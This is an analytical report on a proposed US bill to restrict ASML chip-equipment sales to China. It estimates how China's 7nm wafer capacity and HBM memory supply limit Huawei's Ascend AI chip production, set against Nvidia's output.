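Supporters chose the defence bill because Congress passes it every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip measures, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By then, negotiators had softened the limits on servicing so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, while the House substitute sets it at 240.

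Five days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and needed changes, and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not make them in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A new Congress meets in January, so the bill would have to be reintroduced if it had not passed by then. Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

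### How each outcome would affect the targets

If Congress passes the bill at the end of December with a 150-day deadline, allies would have until about the end of May 2027. The House substitute would give them until late August, or late October with the extension. Chinese buyers would use that time to stockpile, as they did before earlier controls. They spent about half a billion dollars a month on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Five months of spending at that rate would buy about 30 immersion scanners, enough for almost 90,000 wafers a month in the middle case. This is an upper limit, because some of the money is spent on dry machines and many scanners go to memory and 28nm plants. ASML might also be unable to build extra machines that quickly.

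After the deadline, the 100,000 target would depend on servicing. If US officials granted servicing licences freely, China could reach the target with the scanners it already has, provided it could get the other machines. If they refused most licences, output might grow more slowly and yield would probably suffer, but China could still protect its advanced plants at the expense of others. ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to enforce only the bare minimum, which makes freely granted licences the more likely case while it is in office.

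Losing imports would set back the 2030 target much more than the nearer one. Making 600,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below would take roughly 170 more scanners than the nearer target, and they would have to come from a Chinese industry that had only trial machines. Otherwise, China would have to move most of the immersion scanners out of its memory and 28nm plants, but AI chips need memory too. The target would be easier to meet if much of the extra 500,000 wafers a month turned out to be for older nodes, which need fewer immersion exposures. At ten exposures per wafer, for instance, the extra wafers would take 43 scanners instead of 171.

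If the bill slips into 2027 or fails, China can keep buying immersion scanners. At the earlier rate of spending, it could buy up to six during each month of delay, adding about 17,500 wafers a month of lithography capacity in the middle case. Four more years of such purchases could provide enough scanners for the 2030 target, but only if most of them went to advanced plants. The tightest constraint would then be the supply of American inspection, etching and deposition machines, which existing controls keep from China's advanced plants.

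A negotiated Dutch and Japanese ban would slow China about as much as the American one. It would probably be easier to enforce, because Dutch officials could refuse export licences and ASML would not have to choose between Dutch policy and American law. A partial deal that stopped new sales but allowed maintenance would leave the 100,000 target largely intact but put the 2030 target in serious doubt.

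## How many AI chips the added wafers could yield

If China processed 100,000 7nm-class wafers a month and used half of them for AI, it could make roughly 13 million chips a year like the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026. That is more than twice as many chips as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, though each would be far weaker. But most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies make so little of it that most of those 13 million chips would have to use slower memory.

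### From wafers to finished chips

The number of finished AI chips depends on six inputs:

AI chips per year = 12 × wafers per month × share used for AI × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

An Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and 143 such dies fit on a wafer. The low die yield in the table is Goldman Sachs' estimate for SMIC in 2026. The other two, 38% and 58%, come from using the simple yield formula to adjust rival estimates for Huawei's older 665 mm² die (20% from CSIS and 40% from the Financial Times) to the smaller die. The packaging yields are 75% from CSIS, 80% from Epoch AI and an assumed 90%.

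| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers used for AI chips (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Die yield | 23% | 38% | 58% |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Finished chips per AI wafer | 12 | 22 | 37 |
| Chips a year from 20,000 wafers a month | 0.9 million | 2.6 million | 6.3 million |
| Chips a year from 100,000 wafers a month | 4.4 million | 13 million | 31 million |
| Chips a year from 600,000 wafers a month | 27 million | 78 million | 188 million |

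Before memory is considered, yield affects the estimate most. Going from low to high yield multiplies it by 2.5, compared with 2.3 for the share of wafers and 1.2 for packaging.

The share of wafers used for AI chips would probably rise as China's total output grows, because phones need a fairly fixed number of wafers. Processors for 30 to 40 million Huawei phones a year take roughly 9,300 to 12,400 wafers a month. That is about half of a total output of 20,000 wafers a month, but about a tenth of 100,000. If Huawei moved all those phones to its new stacked processor, their processors could take 26,000 to 35,000 wafers a month.

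Later Ascend chips will each need more silicon. The Ascend 960 should have twice the computing power of the 950 but uses the same N+3 process, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per chip. If each 960 has four 400 mm² dies, a wafer would yield half as many 960s as 950s, with the same total computing power. The table's results are therefore best read as "Ascend 950 equivalents".

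### Ascend production and the faster roadmap

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US export-control official, who gave a ceiling of 200,000. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by Mizuho Securities, which put the 910C's yield at around 30%.

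| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | – |
| Mizuho, May 2025, in TechNode | 700,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000, without smuggled memory |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI bases its Huawei volumes on other analysts' estimates, so its figure for 2025 does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's. For 2026, it worked out how many chips each source of memory could support and arrived at 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 older 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The PR and DT versions of the 950 have the same computing die but different memory. The total of 1.5 million matches the number of Ascends that Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. It also fits the plan described in RCR Wireless's *Huawei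 to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. Its original roadmap put the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 rotating chairman David Wang announced a 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third. Cooter (2026) says in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that the 960DT will arrive nine months early. The 970 is still due in 2028, and an Ascend 980 should follow in 2029, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

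An earlier launch does not give Huawei more wafers or memory, and the company admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* also lists the 960 with 288 GB of memory per chip, compared with 144 GB for the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips.

Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, but did not say how many chips each contained. If all were the 384-chip CloudMatrix model, they would hold about 384,000 chips. Many could be smaller, so this total is a poor check on the production estimates.

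### Who gets the wafers

In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought phone processors made better business sense for SMIC than Ascend dies. A rough comparison of sales per wafer supports this for the 910C but not for the 950. At CSIS's yields, a wafer produces about six finished 910Cs, worth $120,000 if each sells for $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. At a 60% yield, the same wafer could supply standard Kirin 9030 processors for about 270 of Huawei's cheapest Mate 90 phones, which would sell for about $240,000 in total. The 950's dies are smaller, so a wafer produces 22 AI chips, worth about $440,000 at the same $20,000 each. All these prices cover many parts besides the processor.

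Unlike AI chips, phones don't need HBM, so if Huawei runs short of it, it can still use its wafers for phones. SemiAnalysis points out that other Chinese phone brands, unlike Huawei, can buy processors made by TSMC, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole country's phones.

Officials reportedly rank Huawei first among designers of AI chips and Cambricon second. TMTPost's July 2026 column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, although only about one die in five meets its specification. McGuire puts the goal at 300,000.

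These figures make it possible to estimate how many wafers the largest users needed in 2026:

| Use | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s, middle case | 4,100 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0–5,600, depending on how many dies came from the TSMC stock |
| 30–40 million Huawei phones | 9,300–12,400 |
| 500,000 Cambricon chips | 3,300–6,500, assuming one or two dies the size of the 910B's |
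| Total | 17,000–29,000 |

Server processors, network chips and a dozen smaller AI designers would add to the total. Even so, an output of only 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month can explain why Liang and Li found fifteen companies competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity in July. If SMIC had reached the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, a severe wafer shortage would be harder to explain, unless yields were much lower than estimated here.

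TMTPost's 43% could include chips for Huawei's phones or cover only AI chips. The table implies a total of 31,000 to 51,000 wafers a month in the first case and 10,000 to 23,000 in the second.

### Why memory could be the tighter limit

HBM is fast because thousands of very short wires link each stack to the logic die beside it. Together, these wires carry far more data per second than the connections to ordinary memory on a circuit board.

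Memory speed matters most during decode, the stage when a language model writes its answer. The model produces a small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each piece. In the earlier stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and does more calculation for each byte it reads, so slower memory reduces performance less than it does in decode.

HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, the computer memory it is built from, because each added layer is another chance for a defect. If 95% of layers were good and correctly joined, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks. According to SemiAnalysis, as of September 2025 the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT had not installed the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines to HBM. It could buy machines from Japan to make the vertical channels that connect the layers,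 and Chinese packaging companies such as JCET were preparing to do the stacking.

SemiAnalysis argued at the time that HBM, rather than logic wafers, would limit Ascend production. It estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, and expected them to run out by the end of 2025. It expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, SMIC's logic lines could have supported more than 5 million.

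That last figure assumes that nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to Ascend. Before packaging losses, five million 910Cs would take about 35,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield, or 52,000 at CSIS's 20%. SemiAnalysis also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could make "millions" of Ascend dies a month, which is impossible because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size. But even at a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give almost 2 million two-die chips a year before packaging losses, many more than CXMT's memory could support.

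China's requests in trade talks support the argument. Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. However, it may have based its requests on what it thought it could get.

### Testing the forecast against 2026

SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 1.5 million, mainly because Huawei found another kind of memory. The table shows where the memory came from.

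| Chips in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to LPDDR, the type used in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM has held up better than the forecast for total production. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to SemiAnalysis' 250,000 to 300,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT's wafers. SemiAnalysis had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slower memory matters less, and gave it half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. The stockpile of foreign HBM lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected, with enough left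 at the start of 2026 for about 280,000 910Cs.

The source of the HBM in the 950DT is uncertain. Huawei says it designed the memory itself, but it has given few details about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Downing wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026), that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun producing HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, but only in small quantities.

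If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 may be too high, because it would require almost a million stacks from CXMT and XMC. Huawei could also be using foreign stacks, or another Chinese company may be making HBM without saying so. Orders for Huawei's chips suggest that it expects a substantial supply of stacks from somewhere. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would take about 640,000 stacks. The data centre is still under construction, so the plan does not show how many chips Huawei has delivered.

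Huawei's pricing also suggests that memory is limiting production. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT, the version that needs HBM, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. But the article also attributes Huawei's failure to meet demand to limited production capacity, and Tobin, writing in the New York Times, cites experts and industry insiders who say SMIC has struggled to make enough chips. Memory and wafers could both be in short supply, with HBM limiting output of the 950DT and wafers limiting output of the 950PR and some of the chips from smaller designers.

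### How many logic wafers Chinese memory could use

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. It measures this in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The table converts these estimates into logic wafers, using the middle-case yields.

| Year | H100 equivalents | Ascend 950 equivalents | Logic wafers per month |
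|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 million | 0.24 million | 900 |
| 2028 | about 1 million | 2 million | 7,600 |
| 2030, optimistic scenario | 12–18 million | 24–36 million | 91,000–137,000 |

These figures cover only Huawei. Including the other designers' share of CXMT's memory would raise the number of wafers needed by about 30% in 2026 and 50% in 2028. The total would still be only about 11,000 wafers a month in 2028, when China is supposed to be producing 100,000. Better yields would reduce the number needed.

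Memory therefore affects the result most. In 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would support only about 3 million Ascend 950 equivalents, while 100,000 wafers a month could yield 13 million in the middle case and 4.4 million in the low case.

The forecast for 2028 already assumes very fast growth. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. As a result, much of the capacity CXMT adds in one year increases AI chip production only in the next.

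The optimistic scenario for 2030 would require Chinese plants to process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them, or 600,000, for HBM. That equals China's target for logic wafers under the larger reading. Some analysts expect total DRAM capacity of 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the logic wafers in the table to between 64,000 and 96,000 a month.

CXMT has more money for the expansion than it used to. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports sharply higher profits, and *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) describes a wider range of planned HBM products. However, the shortage that raised its profits also makes ordinary DRAM more profitable, so CXMT gives up more income for each line it converts to HBM.

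Huawei could also use extra logic wafers to make more chips like the 950PR, and the 960PR may follow that pattern. Or it could put more logic beside each stack of HBM. Doubling the logic per gigabyte would double the number of wafers Huawei could use with a given memory supply, though the extra computing circuits would often sit idle during decode, waiting for data.

Smuggling HBM would still leave Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Its estimates of actual smuggling are speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

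### Compared with Nvidia and the rest of the world

*How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026) cites an estimate by Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies would probably make just 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as foreign ones. Fist also said that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory capacity as Chinese companies.

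Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's chip count at about a quarter of Nvidia's (1.5 million compared with 5.9 million), but its computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100 equivalents compared with 23 million). Fist's 2% is therefore more plausible as a measure of computing power than of chip count, if the comparison also includes other foreign companies' chips.

The memory figure probably refers to HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make just under 15% of the world's DRAM in 2026, so foreign companies could not be making 70 times as much memory overall as Chinese companies. The ratio is believable for HBM, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers.

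In a comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also finds Huawei far behind Nvidia. In McGuire's median case, Huawei produces less than 3% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In the high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its total computing power still falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the two cases. Huawei's percentage falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from about five times in 2025.

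Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share even lower, at less than 1% of US competitors' computing capacity. That figure covers only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips, so it leaves out about half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

McGuire also argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would be virtually impossible and would still leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. In the middle case, China's 2030 target of 600,000 wafers a month could yield 78 million Ascend 950 equivalents a year, almost a hundred times Huawei's production in 2025. These chips would have the computing power of about 39 million H100s, or 40% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month would provide about 7%. Both percentages assume enough memory for every chip.

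These comparisons use the chips' theoretical maximum speeds. In practice, Huawei's share is probably lower, because its software is less mature and more of its chips' capacity goes unused. Huawei compares slightly better on memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, it would produce 3.2% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2028, compared with 1% of Nvidia's total computing power.

### Whether domestic supply will catch up

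Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told programming contestants in November 2025 that he expects a surplus of computing power rather than a shortage, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Ren has also said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency across China's chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS thinks such predictions should be taken seriously because the Chinese government will keep supporting the industry even if the wider economy is weak.

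Less than a year after Ren predicted a surplus, Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. SMIC's Zhao Haijun expects the shortage of foundry capacity to last into 2028. His forecast is not specifically about 7nm, but companies with new plants have little reason to exaggerate how long customers will wait. A surplus after 2028 is still possible, especially if China meets its wafer target and demand grows slowly.

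Chinese companies' growing market share is weaker evidence of ample supply, because a company's share can rise when a competitor leaves, even if its own customers are still waiting for chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese companies had more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) links their gains to both Nvidia's retreat and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

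Buyers' budgets could eventually become a limit too. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's market for computing power could reach 646 billion yuan (about $94 billion) by 2030. At $20,000 each, that would buy 4.7 million Ascend 950DTs, which would require about 18,000 AI wafers a month in the middle case. To sell the 13 million chips that 100,000 wafers could provide, Chinese companies would need lower prices, a much larger market or exports. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

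### What Nvidia's access to China would change

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 in China. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so China would need about 23,000 AI wafers a month to make enough Ascend 950s to match those imports. The imported chips would also come with HBM.

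Large imports would therefore ease the shortage at once but take customers from Huawei and its rivals. Nvidia's chips would appeal most to companies training new models. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese AI companies still train mostly on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run the finished models. Tobin notes an exception, the Chinese company Zhipu, which said in January that it had built its latest model entirely with Huawei's chips and software.

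Beijing has so far been reluctant to let this happen, and reportedly told customs officers to block the H200. McGuire considered China's earlier refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 a negotiating tactic, while SemiAnalysis predicted that China would change its mind once Huawei ran out of HBM. That choice has become less urgent because the 950PR's slower memory lets Huawei keep increasing output without waiting for more Chinese HBM, though CXMT may also supply the slower memory.

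Shares in suppliers to Huawei's Ascend line and in Chinese equipment, packaging and memory makers rose after the US tightened its restrictions in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. As long as Chinese AI companies can't get Nvidia's best chips, they will probably buy nearly every Ascend that Huawei can finish, even at higher prices.
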